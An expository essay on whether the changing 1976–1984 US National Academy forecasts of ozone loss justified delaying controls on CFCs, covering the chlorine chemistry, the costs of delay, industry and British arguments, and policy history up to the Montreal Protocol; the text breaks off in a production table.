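# Whether unstable forecasts of ozone loss justified delaying controls on CFCs

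## CFCs, ozone and ten years of changing forecasts

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable industrial gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases would slowly thin the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Over the next ten years the US National Academy of Sciences, a private society that advises the federal government, repeatedly revised its estimate of how much ozone the world would eventually lose, from about 7 per cent in 1976 to 16.5 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. Some people thought such unstable estimates were a reason to delay controls, while others thought the parts of the case that had not changed were reason enough to act. Governments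 did not agree on binding international cuts until 1987.

### The ozone layer and the gases

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Sunlight produces it in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, which holds about nine-tenths of all ozone. Scientists usually track total ozone, the amount in a vertical column of air above one spot, and express it in Dobson units.

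Ozone absorbs most UV-B, the band of sunlight that burns skin and damages DNA. The rule of thumb around 1980 was that 1 per cent less ozone lets through about 2 per cent more UV-B. According to the European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980), a review for member governments, the US National Cancer Institute estimated that each 1 per cent increase in UV-B would cause about 2 per cent more cases of the more common, less deadly skin cancers, so 1 per cent less ozone would mean about 4 per cent more cases. By that rule, a 3 per cent loss of ozone would mean roughly 12 per cent more of these cancers. The Commission also cited a Dutch model in which cases in the Netherlands rose about two and a half times after a 16.5 per cent loss. British scientists thought the UV factor was too high, but even with a lower factor, the changes in the ozone forecasts meant large changes in the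 number of people expected to get skin cancer.

CFCs succeeded because they react so little. They do not burn, smell or stain, they keep well in a can, and they are among the least toxic chemicals in use, according to *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute. Europe and the United States each consumed about 40 per cent of world output. The European Commission's *Fluorocarbons in the environment* (1977) attributes 70 to 80 per cent of European use to aerosols, 10 to 20 per cent to refrigeration and air conditioning, and most of the rest to polyurethane foam. Aerosols made up an even larger share of emissions, because a can empties its gas within months while a refrigerator holds it for years. Deodorants, antiperspirants and hair products accounted for over half of the world's releases, and home refrigerators for less than 1 per cent.

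Molina and Rowland saw that this same inertness made CFCs dangerous. CFCs barely break down in the lower atmosphere, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, short-wave ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Because chlorine acts as a catalyst, a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The total ozone loss was much harder to predict. Modellers had to combine more than a hundred chemical reactions with a description of how air carries gases up and down. Most official forecasts came from one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single average column where conditions vary only with height.

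### Steady-state depletion and the loss already under way

The headline figures are all estimates of steady-state depletion: the percentage of total ozone that the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed at a fixed yearly rate for many decades. A leaking tank gives the idea. Let E be the yearly release, S the stock of CFCs in the air and τ the atmospheric lifetime, the average time a molecule lasts before something destroys it. The stock then changes at the rate

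dS/dt = E − S/τ

While the stock is small, almost everything people release adds to it. As it grows, more breaks down each year, until at S = Eτ the losses equal the releases and the stock stops growing. A stock that starts at zero reaches Eτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) after t years, and gets to half its final level after about 0.7τ.

The Academy's 1976 numbers fit this sketch well. The Academy forecast an eventual loss of 7 per cent, and the chemists on its panel expected half of that to take roughly 50 years, according to *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation*, a November 1976 news report in Physics Today. A half-time of 50 years implies a lifetime of about 72 years, and so a starting pace of 7/72, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. Resources gave the same pace. In the sketch, ozone loss is proportional to the stock of CFCs, as it was in the models of the late 1970s at the release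 rates of the day, according to *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980), by an expert committee of the United Nations Environment Programme.

A steady-state figure cannot refer to a specific time, as Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues pointed out in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment. They added that CFCs would not come near steady state within a hundred years. Newspapers tended to miss this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*, an opinion piece of March 1984, presented the older Academy figure as a loss "over the next century". A steady-state figure also applies only if emissions stop growing. At 3 per cent growth a year, the highest rate that Johnston and colleagues used, emissions double in about 23 years and CFC concentrations never level off.

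The loss already under way was much smaller, and estimates of it also changed. It was put at about 0.5 per cent in 1976. UNEP's committee estimated about 2 per cent in November 1979 and less than 1 per cent two years later, in UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981). None of these losses was large enough to show up in measurements, so measuring ozone could not settle the matter while the forecasts were shifting. Total ozone over the middle latitudes can swing by 25 per cent from day to day, and the committee judged in 1979 that the monitoring network could detect no man-made trend smaller than 3 to 6 per cent. By 1981 better statistics had lowered the threshold to 2 per cent, or perhaps 4 once the committee allowed for weather effects that the statistics might miss. Three studies of the record for the 1970s found a rise of about 1 per cent, which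 was indistinguishable from no change.

### The four Academy estimates

Later accounts often attach these figures to the wrong year or the wrong body, and writers of the period also made mistakes. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gave the 1976 estimate as 7.5 per cent, but three accounts from 1976 and 1977 put it at about 7. The Christian Science Monitor attributed NASA's forecast of 15 to 18 per cent to the Academy. The Academy's 1979 figure was 16.5 per cent. Its panel started with a model result of 18.6 per cent and reduced it, mainly to account for greenhouse effects and the possible destruction of CFCs in the lower atmosphere.

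Johnston and colleagues attributed the range of 5 to 9 per cent to the international assessment of 1981, and the Monitor attributed it to the Academy's report of 1982. Both attributions are correct. The National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, wrote the 1982 report, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to its preface, the committees extended their work into March 1982 so that they could use the results of the international workshop of May 1981. The two reports therefore count as one piece of evidence. In an appendix to the same volume, *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone put the eventual loss at perhaps 6 per cent.

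| Academy report | Emissions held constant at | Central figure | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1973 rate | about 7% | 2–20% | Physics Today; Resources |
| 1979 | rate of the mid- to late 1970s | 16.5% | 5–28% (plus or minus 11.5 points, 95% confidence) | European Commission; Jacobs |
| 1982 | rate of the mid- to late 1970s | range only; perhaps 6% in the appendix | 5–9% | The Christian Science Monitor; Cicerone |
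| 1984 | rate of about 1980 | range only | 2–4% | The Christian Science Monitor; Johnston and colleagues |

The first revision multiplied the central estimate of ozone loss by about 2.4. The next, in 1982, gave a range that was lower by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. By 1984 the estimate was between an eighth and a quarter of its 1979 level.

The changing base year explains little of this. World releases of the two main gases, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell by about a fifth between 1974 and 1980, so if forecast ozone loss were proportional to emissions, it would have fallen by no more than that. Reruns of the same case at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory are a cleaner test, because almost every year its modellers kept emissions at the 1974 rate and updated only the science. According to Johnston and colleagues, the laboratory's forecasts of ozone loss were 14 per cent in 1975, 7 in 1977, 19 in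 1979, 5 in 1981, 4 in 1984 and 7 in 1985.

Revised reaction rates and newly added chemistry caused most of the changes in the forecasts. In 1976 the Academy's panel added chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily ties up chlorine, to its calculations, and the predicted loss fell by a factor of about 1.85. Laboratory measurements over the next few years suggested that ozone was more sensitive to chlorine, and the estimates rose. After 1979 chemists revised the rates of several reactions involving the hydroxyl radical, a short-lived fragment of water, and the estimates fell again. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid, where it does no harm, and ties up nitrogen dioxide, so a model with less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere has less active chlorine there. Johnston and colleagues traced most of the variation since 1977 to this hydrogen chemistry and little of it to the rates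 of the chlorine reactions.

The 1976 range in the table includes every later figure, but the 1984 estimate lies entirely below the 5 per cent floor that the 1979 panel had given with 95 per cent confidence. The narrow ranges of 1982 and 1984 probably reflect only part of the uncertainty, rather than progress in reducing it. UNEP's committee gave a similar range in 1981, 5 to 10 per cent, and explained that it covered only uncertainty about the hydrogen chemistry and about transport in the lower stratosphere. In 1985 two NASA scientists, Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass, varied all the inputs of their model at random within the known errors. Their 329 runs gave a mean loss of 6.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. One standard deviation either side of the mean runs from almost nothing to nearly 12 per cent, and even that leaves out any reaction nobody had thought of, a limitation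 the 1976 panel had also noted for its own range.

The low 1984 estimate also changed within a year. In 1985, modellers working with Johnston and colleagues held emissions at the 1980 rate and calculated ozone losses of about 5 to 9 per cent, which returned the estimate to its 1981 level. Small changes in several reaction rates were enough to cause the increase.

### Controls from 1976 to 1987

The Academy advised a short pause in September 1976, but within weeks the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on CFC propellants in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants, and the EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission followed. In May 1977 the three agencies published a joint timetable. Companies would have to stop making CFCs for aerosols by 15 October 1978 and stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and no new stock could enter commerce after 15 April 1979. Medical sprays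 and other essential products were exempt. The agencies expected the ban to cut US CFC emissions by 60 per cent. It took effect in 1978, when the Academy's best estimate of ozone loss was still 7 per cent.

Other countries were slower. In March 1980 the European Community settled for a cap on production capacity and a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. In October 1980 the EPA announced that it was considering a limit on total CFC production, which would have covered refrigeration, foams and solvents. Estimates of ozone loss then began to fall, a new administration took office in Washington, and no rule followed. In March 1984 The Christian Science Monitor reported that the EPA was still monitoring the question of refrigerants.

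Meanwhile, CFC uses that the aerosol ban did not cover were growing. Among the companies that reported their figures, yearly use in sprays and open foams, which release their gas at once, fell from 610,000 to 350,000 tonnes between 1974 and 1980. Use in refrigeration and closed foams rose from 203,000 to 290,000 tonnes over the same period. UNEP's committee warned in 1981 that this growth could eventually cancel the reduction in aerosol use.

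International talks opened in Stockholm in January 1982 and led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed its parties to do research and share information but required no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century.

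### Three things that "delay" can mean

Arguments about this history go wrong when they use "delay" to mean several kinds of waiting. A good defence of a two-year pause does not justify a seven-year lull, and a cost estimate for one cannot be used for the other.

In 1976 the Academy's committee under the statistician John Tukey advised the two-year pause to allow time for better measurements. Regulation should begin as soon as the data improved, and after two years at the latest, if a loss of more than a few per cent still looked like a major possibility. Tukey contrasted this with the position of the CFC industry, which wanted to wait two years in any case. American agencies started writing rules without waiting, but their first deadline fell 25 months after the report, so in practice the rule-making took up the time the committee had allowed.

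The US lull is the period between the EPA's 1980 notice and the Montreal Protocol when the United States adopted no new controls on CFCs. Nobody fixed its length in advance. The aerosol ban stayed in force, so the lull applied to the other uses of CFCs (refrigerants, foams and solvents) and to their growth.

Waiting for measured loss means adding no controls until instruments show that ozone has declined. The wait has no time limit, and its length depends on the smallest loss the instruments can detect. The network of 1979 could detect a loss of 3 per cent at best, which would have taken about three decades to reach at the 1976 pace of about 0.1 percentage points a year. The Monitor's writer came close to this position in 1984, when he urged governments not to ban a useful product until someone had identified the danger more clearly than in the case of CFCs. UNEP's committee had already pointed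 out in 1981 that if governments acted only after observing a certain loss, that loss would probably persist for decades before the ozone recovered.

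## The case for waiting for better forecasts

The most careful argument for waiting came from scientists who expected governments to regulate CFCs eventually. Tukey's committee made it in the National Research Council's *Halocarbons, Environmental Effects of Chlorofluoromethane Release*, which the Academy released in September 1976 with a chemistry report from Herbert Gutowsky's panel. According to *Resources*, the committee thought selective regulation "almost certain to be necessary at some time" but could not yet say when it should start or how strict it should be, so it advised a pause of at most two years.

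Kaufman (1977), in *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised the reasoning for a congress of automotive engineers. He wrote that the case for regulation already seemed strong, but the calculations had known gaps, and current research would close some of them. Such research justifies a pause only if the pause does little damage and the results are likely to be useful. The two Academy reports gave figures for both conditions.

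### What a short delay would cost

The committee compared halving CFC releases in 1977 with halving them in 1979. Assuming an eventual ozone loss of 7 per cent, it calculated that the two-year delay would change the loss at any future date by at most one-sixth of 1 per cent. It expected perhaps fewer than five extra deaths a year after more than a century. The delay would change the amount of CFCs in the air by at most a tenth of what was already there, and the committee thought the effect on climate would probably be too small to detect.

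The first of these figures is easy to check. At the release rate of 1973, the world was due to lose about 0.1 percentage points of ozone a year at first. Halving releases saves half of that, so putting the cut off for two years costs

2 × ½ × 0.1 = 0.1 percentage points.

The committee's upper limit, 0.17 points, is somewhat higher. Kaufman estimated that each year of delay would add about 0.1 points of ozone loss, or 0.2 for a two-year delay, which is the loss that two years of full releases would cause. The three figures are close enough to suggest that the committee did not understate the effect of delay.

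The estimate of deaths also looks reasonable, but it refers to a date when most of the extra CFCs would have left the air. The committee's forecast implies an atmospheric lifetime of 72 years, so only a quarter of the extra ozone loss would remain after a century. Resources' *The Chlorofluorocarbon Problem* (1982) put American deaths from melanoma, the most dangerous of the main skin cancers, at about 3,500 a year. It applied the usual fourfold rule, a 4 per cent rise for each 1 per cent of ozone lost, to skin cancers of all kinds. In *EPA Regulation of Chlorofluorocarbons* (1981), the law professor Robert Rabin gave a rise of about 2 per cent for melanoma. On those assumptions, a loss of one-sixth of 1 per cent would cause 12 to 23 extra American deaths a year at its peak and 3 to 6 a year a century later. Over the whole life of the extra CFCs, that is very roughly 800 to 1,700 deaths, ignoring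 population growth and the years a cancer takes to develop.

The harm from delay also depends on the forecast. If the eventual loss were 20 per cent, the top of the 1976 range, each year of waiting would do almost three times as much damage. In 1979 the Academy forecast a larger and faster loss than it had in 1976. Rabin reports that the Academy expected half of the 16.5 per cent loss within 35 years, which implies a starting pace of about 0.33 percentage points a year, more than three times the pace in the 1976 forecast. The table scales the committee's ceiling in proportion to the starting pace.

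| Forecast of eventual ozone loss | Cost of a two-year delay | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (1976, central estimate) | 0.17 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% (1976, top of the range) | 0.5 points | 2.4 points |
| 16.5% (1979, central estimate) | 0.6 points | 2.8 points |

At 0.1 percentage points a year, ten years of unchanged releases would reduce total ozone by about 1 per cent, which would lead to about 4 per cent more cases of the common skin cancers. The table's figures are slightly lower because they start from the committee's figure for halving releases, not ending them. All these figures assume that releases stay constant, and would be higher if releases grew.

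A two-year pause therefore seems to do little harm even on the worst forecast in the committee's range. A ten-year pause is harder to defend, because on the 1979 forecast it would destroy nearly 3 per cent of the ozone layer, about as much as the total eventual loss that the Academy forecast in 1984.

### What two years of research could settle

Gutowsky's panel thought two years of vigorous work could narrow its forecast of ozone loss from a tenfold range, 2 to 20 per cent, to a fourfold or fivefold one. Physics Today listed the errors the panel could quantify. Seven poorly known reaction rates contributed a fivefold range, and the simplifications of a one-dimensional model a threefold one. The treatment of reactions driven by sunlight and the measurements of natural gases in the stratosphere each contributed a twofold range.

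If these errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, giving a combined range of about ninefold, close to the panel's figure. Perfect values for the seven reaction rates would have cut this to about 4.4-fold. The panel was therefore hoping for a great deal, either near-perfect rates or good progress on several sources of error at once, though laboratories knew how to do much of the work.

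The range mattered because its two ends called for different policies. A government that expected a 2 per cent loss might control only deodorants, while one that expected 20 per cent would also have to consider refrigerators and car air conditioners. At a conference in Logan, Utah, that same week, whose proceedings appeared as Huntress and Maple (1977), *International Conference on Problems Related to the Stratosphere*, one questioner recalled the Academy writing that reasonable people would consider a 20 per cent loss disastrous and a 2 per cent loss not serious. Neither he nor Russell Peterson, the chairman of the federal Council on Environmental Quality, was sure that everyone would agree about the 2 per cent loss.

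Other researchers had confirmed Molina and Rowland's results, but the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1977)387* (1977) pointed out that they had all used essentially the same basic data and similar one-dimensional models. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because an error in the shared data would have affected all their results. This was also a reason to want new measurements instead of more calculations.

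Still, the expected progress was unlikely to change the basic decision. A fourfold range centred on 7 per cent runs from 3.5 to 14 per cent, and a fivefold range from about 3 to 16. With either range, a loss of more than a few per cent would still have looked like a major possibility, which was the committee's test for regulating. The central estimate would have had to fall to 1.5 per cent to bring the top of a fourfold range down to 3 per cent. Governments were much more likely to learn from the pause how far to go than whether to act at all, which fits the committee's view that some regulation was almost certain.

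Three years of research narrowed the range almost as much as the panel had hoped. The top of the Academy's 1979 range, 5 to 28 per cent, was a little under six times the bottom. But the narrower range proved unreliable, since the 1984 forecast fell outside it.

### The industry's case

DuPont, an American chemical company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, welcomed the committee's advice. Its speaker at Logan was Robert Reichert, who ran government affairs in the company's legal department. Opponents of delay said there was already enough evidence to act. Reichert replied that there is always enough evidence if action is necessary, because regulators who have to decide will use whatever they have. He thought the main question was when they had to decide, and that they should wait if waiting would do little damage, better answers were on the way, and time to prepare would reduce the economic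 harm.

This argument is sound but limited, and Reichert could cite the committee's figure of one-sixth of 1 per cent in support. He overstated it when he added that the answer depended very little on whether the eventual loss was 7 or 20 per cent. The difference is about a third of a percentage point for a two-year delay, which one might fairly call small, but about 1.6 points for a ten-year delay.

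He also repeated a promise that the producers had made in 1974, at the first congressional hearing on the subject. They would voluntarily cut production as far as necessary if the facts showed that continued use of certain CFCs could endanger health. In the meantime, they wanted to avoid restrictions that might prove pointless.

DuPont continued to oppose further controls after the aerosol ban. In a September 1986 position statement, it recalled its reasons: any ozone loss would be gradual, it had expected science to answer the main questions fairly soon, world production of CFCs was no longer growing, measurements had found no lasting change in global ozone, and models predicted no significant change for several decades. Each of these reasons was respectable at the time, and the Academy agreed that any loss would be gradual.

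The producers also paid for research. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) reports that DuPont invited other manufacturers to a seminar on the environmental effects of CFCs in July 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published. Fifteen companies came and set up a joint programme. By June 1985 it had reviewed about 580 proposals and funded projects worth $16.9 million. The largest share, $5.4 million, went to atmospheric measurements. An industry that wanted only to delay controls could have spent less, but $17 million over 13 years was also a modest expense if it helped to delay them.

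Another argument for waiting was that the United States could achieve little by acting alone. By 1980 it accounted for only about a third of world emissions. Rabin reports an EPA calculation that an immediate 70 per cent cut in American emissions, with no action by other countries, would reduce the eventual ozone loss only from 32 to 26 per cent. The calculation assumed that emissions stayed at their projected 1990 level from 1990 on. American users would bear the whole cost of the cut and prevent less than a fifth of the loss. The EPA agreed that a large cut made little sense without other countries, but it still rejected wait-and-see in its 1980 notice, because doing nothing would suggest to foreign producers that the United States was not really worried.

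### What users stood to lose

CFCs kept the pressure in a spray can nearly constant until it was empty and produced a fine, even mist. According to the magazine Resources, each alternative had a weakness. Hydrocarbons were cheaper but highly flammable, compressed gases such as nitrogen lost pressure as the can emptied, and hand pumps could not easily spread tiny droplets evenly. Resources predicted that consumers would lose some convenience and efficiency, and possibly some safety, if they switched.

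The uses that remained after the aerosol ban were more important than aerosols. CFCs cooled food, buildings and cars. They expanded the foam in mattresses, car seats and building insulation, and electronics and aerospace firms cleaned circuit boards with them. Rabin, citing a Rand Corporation study, noted that the available technical standards would not have covered some of the most important uses, including car air conditioning and building insulation. In 1982, Resources still called CFCs the best fluids for every kind of refrigeration and said every substitute meant some loss of performance.

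For these reasons the case for waiting was much stronger for refrigerators than for deodorants. Even Peterson, who wanted the agencies to start writing rules at once, agreed. At Logan he contrasted refrigeration with an antiperspirant spray that cost twice as much as the roll-on version. The 1982 Resources article opposed both sweeping action and complete inaction. It argued that broad uncertainty and high costs were reasons not to impose wide-ranging new limits and that continuing current emissions would yield valuable information, but it also raised the concern that nobody knew where near-irreversible damage would begin.

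Some people also thought the harm from ozone loss was tolerable. One questioner at Logan said a 1 per cent rise in skin cancer was equivalent to moving six miles closer to the equator, so a 7 per cent loss of ozone was like moving 84 miles south. If that was such a terrible risk, he said, property prices ought to reflect it. His figures are based on a 2 per cent rise in skin cancer for each 1 per cent of ozone lost. At 4 per cent, which later became the rule of thumb, the distance doubles to 168 miles.

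Ruby Compton, a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, raised a bigger problem with the comparison than its arithmetic when she answered that people can choose whether to move south but not whether someone else thins the ozone above them. She added that a shift affecting everyone could also seriously harm plants and animals. The questioner was right that people accept similar risks for a warmer climate, but that does not give manufacturers permission to impose those risks.

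### British caution and the 1984 verdict on the ban

The British government saw the Academy's report as support for its own caution about regulating. In November 1976 a member of Parliament asked whether Britain would follow a supposed American decision to ban certain aerosols. Denis Howell, answering for the Department of the Environment, said that the Academy wanted further research before anyone decided whether to regulate, according to Hansard (1976), the record of parliamentary debates. He said this view closely matched his department's April report, and that Britain did not need to regulate yet.

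Howell's summary was accurate, but he left out the two-year limit and the committee's belief that regulation was almost certain to be necessary. Without them, the Academy's advice sounds like a reason to wait for as long as the science is unsettled.

British officials also had scientific reasons for caution. By 1980 a British report had stressed that other human activities, such as burning fuel and using fertiliser, affected ozone. According to the European Commission's summary, these effects appreciably slowed the loss caused by CFCs. If so, forecasts based on CFCs alone would exaggerate the danger.

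Political habit also contributed to the case for waiting. A British participant at Logan said that Britain preferred to settle such matters by agreement with industry. When the United States banned the pesticide DDT outright, he said, Britain negotiated a 95 per cent cut that let Scottish sheep farmers keep using it against maggots on their animals. On this view, a government could respond to a danger without regulating. Peterson replied that friendly discussions alone would never get people to face such hazards.

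By 1984 forecasts of ozone loss had fallen twice, and The Christian Science Monitor concluded that the United States had acted "more out of fear than foresight" in banning CFC aerosols. The Monitor acknowledged that supporters had always defended the ban as a precaution and never claimed proof, but it said continuing research was weakening their case. Models had to follow 150 or more reactions among perhaps 50 chemicals, and chemists did not know all the rates even in the laboratory. The National Research Council wanted to monitor ozone through two full sunspot cycles, about 22 years, just to learn how much it varied naturally.

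The writer was right that knowledge was poor in 1978, but his use of the forecasts is less convincing. He measured the fall in predicted ozone loss from the alarming figures of 1979, which came after the ban had taken effect, rather than from the 7 per cent forecast that regulators had when they decided on the ban. The 1984 estimate also assumed emissions at about the 1980 rate, which the ban had helped to lower.

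The writer's doubts about the models apply to the low forecast as much as to the high one. If chemists understood the stratosphere so poorly that their estimate of ozone loss could fall from 16.5 to 3 per cent in five years, it could presumably rise again. He quoted the Council's 1982 warning that there might be more surprises, and agreed that it still held.

### Pauses with and without a deadline

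The best objection to the Academy's pause was that making a rule already takes years. David Pittle, a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, told the Logan conference that in a case this complicated, public comments and court challenges would probably take two to three years. If agencies waited two years before they began, controls would arrive after four or five. He also thought the committee had overstepped its role, since deciding how much risk to accept is a matter of policy, not science.

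Pittle was right about the timetable, though at the committee's rate a five-year delay would have added only about 0.4 percentage points to the ozone loss. The agencies avoided the problem by starting on the rules at once. EPA officials explained in the *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, issued that autumn, that they could expect to finish within the Academy's two years only if they started immediately. Howell had noticed this too, and told Parliament that the Americans had begun preparatory work because their procedures took so long.

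The industry's wait differed from the Academy's pause because the producers kept extending it. In 1974 they said they could get the necessary data in a relatively short time. In 1976 they asked for two years. By 1981, according to Rabin, they wanted no action until measurements showed significant ozone loss. In June 1985 Block and colleagues restated the industry's position. They said that the theory deserved serious concern, but that any international consensus had to rest on convincing measurements and "not theory alone", and that there was time to make those measurements. They gave no date and did not say how large a loss would count as convincing, whereas Tukey's committee had named both a deadline and a test.

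An open-ended wait is easy to prolong because each extension seems to do as little harm as the first, and some promising experiment is always under way. On the 1976 forecast, waiting two more years would reduce ozone by at most a further one-sixth of 1 per cent. But five such extensions could reduce it by up to five-sixths of 1 per cent, and the committee never intended its calculation to justify them.

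In September 1986 DuPont gave up the argument for waiting. It no longer believed that answers would come soon. Twelve years of research had shown how complicated the atmosphere was, and resolving the main uncertainties "could take decades". World production of CFCs had also started to grow again and was back to the level of the mid-1970s. DuPont's measurements and forecasts had not become more alarming. The company still saw no lasting change in global ozone and no immediate danger from current emissions, and its statement did not mention the ozone hole that British scientists had reported the year before.

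Growth in CFC emissions mattered because nobody could say how much of it was safe. All the models now predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to three to five times their current level. DuPont concluded that limiting emissions worldwide would be prudent while research continued, and it backed an international protocol to do so. It also thought manufacturers could introduce substitutes in volume within about five years if they had the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulation had yet provided.

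The company's reversal was a fair application of Reichert's own test. He had said that regulators should wait if better answers were coming and delay did little damage. Once the answers might take decades, both conditions were in doubt. Waiting thirty years would have depleted the ozone layer by about 2.4 per cent, even if emissions had stayed flat and the 1976 central forecast had been right.

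## The case for acting on what was already known

When DuPont accepted limits on CFCs in 1986, it did not rely on any particular forecast of ozone loss. Others had made similar arguments since 1975, based on science that survived every revision: chlorine destroys ozone catalytically, CFCs last for decades, and growing emissions increase the amount in the air. If these points justify controls, governments did not need to know whether the eventual loss would be 3 or 16 per cent.

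### How one chlorine atom destroys so much ozone

The destruction takes two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms combine and release the chlorine, which can then react with more ozone. Each cycle turns one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The free atom would otherwise have joined an oxygen molecule to make new ozone, so its loss also reduces the amount of ozone.

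*Methane and Chlorocarbons in the Earth's Atmosphere* (Rowland, 1985) gives rough timings for the cycle. The first reaction takes about one second and the other about a minute. After about 1,000 cycles, the chlorine usually reacts with methane instead and forms hydrochloric acid, which does not attack ozone. Hydroxyl later frees the chlorine, which goes through this process about 100 times before rain removes it from the lower atmosphere, so each atom completes about 100,000 cycles.

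Most of the revisions after 1979 concerned hydroxyl, and so changed the estimate of how many times a chlorine atom goes through the ozone-destroying cycle. Chemists could have ruled out the danger only by finding that one of the cycle's two reactions hardly happens, or that something removes chlorine from the stratosphere almost at once. Laboratories had measured both reactions and found them very fast.

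### Why CFCs reach the stratosphere intact

Most organic gases disappear from the lower atmosphere because sunlight splits them, rain dissolves them or hydroxyl attacks them. Rowland and Molina checked all three processes in 1973 and found that CFC-11 and CFC-12 do not dissolve in water or react with hydroxyl, and that the sunlight reaching the lower atmosphere passes through them.

Only ultraviolet light with a wavelength below about 230 nanometres splits CFCs, and oxygen and ozone absorb this light high in the atmosphere. At 30 kilometres, where 99 per cent of the oxygen and about 80 per cent of the ozone lie below, a molecule of CFC-11 lasts about a month and one of CFC-12 about a year. But only 1 per cent of the atmosphere lies above that height. Nearly all the CFCs are lower down, where this light cannot reach them, so the average molecule survives for decades.

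Air samples from heights of up to 35 kilometres supported this account. They showed that CFC-11's share of the air falls quickly with height, while the share of carbon tetrafluoride, which sunlight in the stratosphere cannot split, hardly falls. The same air carries both gases upward, so slow mixing cannot explain the difference. The solvent methyl chloroform, by comparison, contains hydrogen, which hydroxyl can attack, and it lasts only about seven years.

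In 1974 Molina and Rowland estimated an atmospheric lifetime of 40 to 80 years for CFC-11 and 75 to 150 years for CFC-12. Rowland reported that by 1985 these ranges had narrowed to 60 to 80 years and 100 to 150 years. Estimates of how long CFCs last were therefore far more stable than the Academy's estimates of how much ozone they would destroy.

### How slowly the stock falls

Once emissions (E) stop, the leaking-tank equation dS/dt = E − S/τ gives a stock that shrinks from S₀ to S₀e^(−t/τ) after t years, where τ is the gas's atmospheric lifetime. The stock halves in about 0.69τ, which is 42 to 55 years for CFC-11 and 69 to 104 years for CFC-12. CFC-12 would take 230 to 345 years to fall to a tenth. The ozone responds later still, because the gas takes years to reach the stratosphere. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere (1975), a group from about a dozen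 US agencies, expected ozone loss to keep growing for about a decade after the last release, and some of it to remain for as much as a century or more.

The same equation shows, without any ozone forecast, how large a cut would stop CFCs from accumulating. Yearly releases would have to fall to the amount the atmosphere breaks down each year. According to AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*, a table of the producers' own figures, companies had made about 6.0 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 8.2 million tonnes of CFC-12 by the end of 1984. Even if all of it was still in the air and had the shortest lifetimes in the 1985 ranges, only about 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 82,000 tonnes of CFC-12 would break down each year. Rowland put yearly releases at about 300,000 and 400,000 tonnes. Stopping the build-up would therefore have taken a cut of about two-thirds in CFC-11 and four-fifths in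 CFC-12, and probably more.

CFCs also warm the climate, and this effect too depends on how much gas is in the air, regardless of the ozone chemistry. Rowland estimated that an added molecule of CFC-11 or CFC-12 traps about 10,000 times as much heat as an added molecule of carbon dioxide. A government that stopped worrying about ozone in 1984 would still have had this reason to limit CFCs, although few people gave it much weight in the debate over controls.

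### Growth against a falling forecast

If ozone loss is proportional to chlorine, then the eventual loss D is

D = kEτ

where k is the percentage of ozone lost for each tonne of CFCs in the air. Revisions to the chemistry change k. If k falls to a third of its old value and emissions then triple, D ends up where it started. At a growth rate g, emissions triple in ln 3/ln(1 + g) years, which is about 16 years at 7 per cent and 37 years at 3 per cent.

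These rates were realistic for the period. Rabin reports that the Rand Corporation expected American CFC production to grow by 7 per cent a year through the 1980s, and that industry data suggested 9 per cent abroad. The forecast actually fell more than threefold, since the midpoint of the Academy's 1984 range was less than a fifth of its 1979 figure. The table shows how long growth would take to cancel either reduction.

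| Growth in emissions | Years to cancel a threefold cut | Years to cancel the cut from 16.5% to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 37 | 58 |
| 7% a year | 16 | 25 |
| 9% a year | 13 | 20 |

So even under the most reassuring revision, ozone loss would be delayed by only a few decades if emissions kept growing. The Academy had made a similar point in 1979, when it thought there was a 75 per cent chance that the loss would exceed 30 per cent if emissions kept growing at 7 per cent a year.

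The example shows that a lower forecast for constant emissions was no reason to ignore growth. It does not prove that a government should have acted at once, because growth is not inevitable, and a government could watch emissions and step in after ten years, before they had tripled. It would then have to deal with a much larger industry and with ten more years of refrigerators and foams that still held their gas.

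### What production actually did

In 1974 it seemed safe to assume that CFC output would keep growing rapidly, because output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 had more than tripled in the ten years to 1973. Output then fell, according to AFEAS figures.

| Year | CFC-11 and CFC-12 produced (tonnes) | Compared with 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 239,724 | 30% |
| 1974 | 812,522 | 100% |
| 1975 | 695,041 | 86% |
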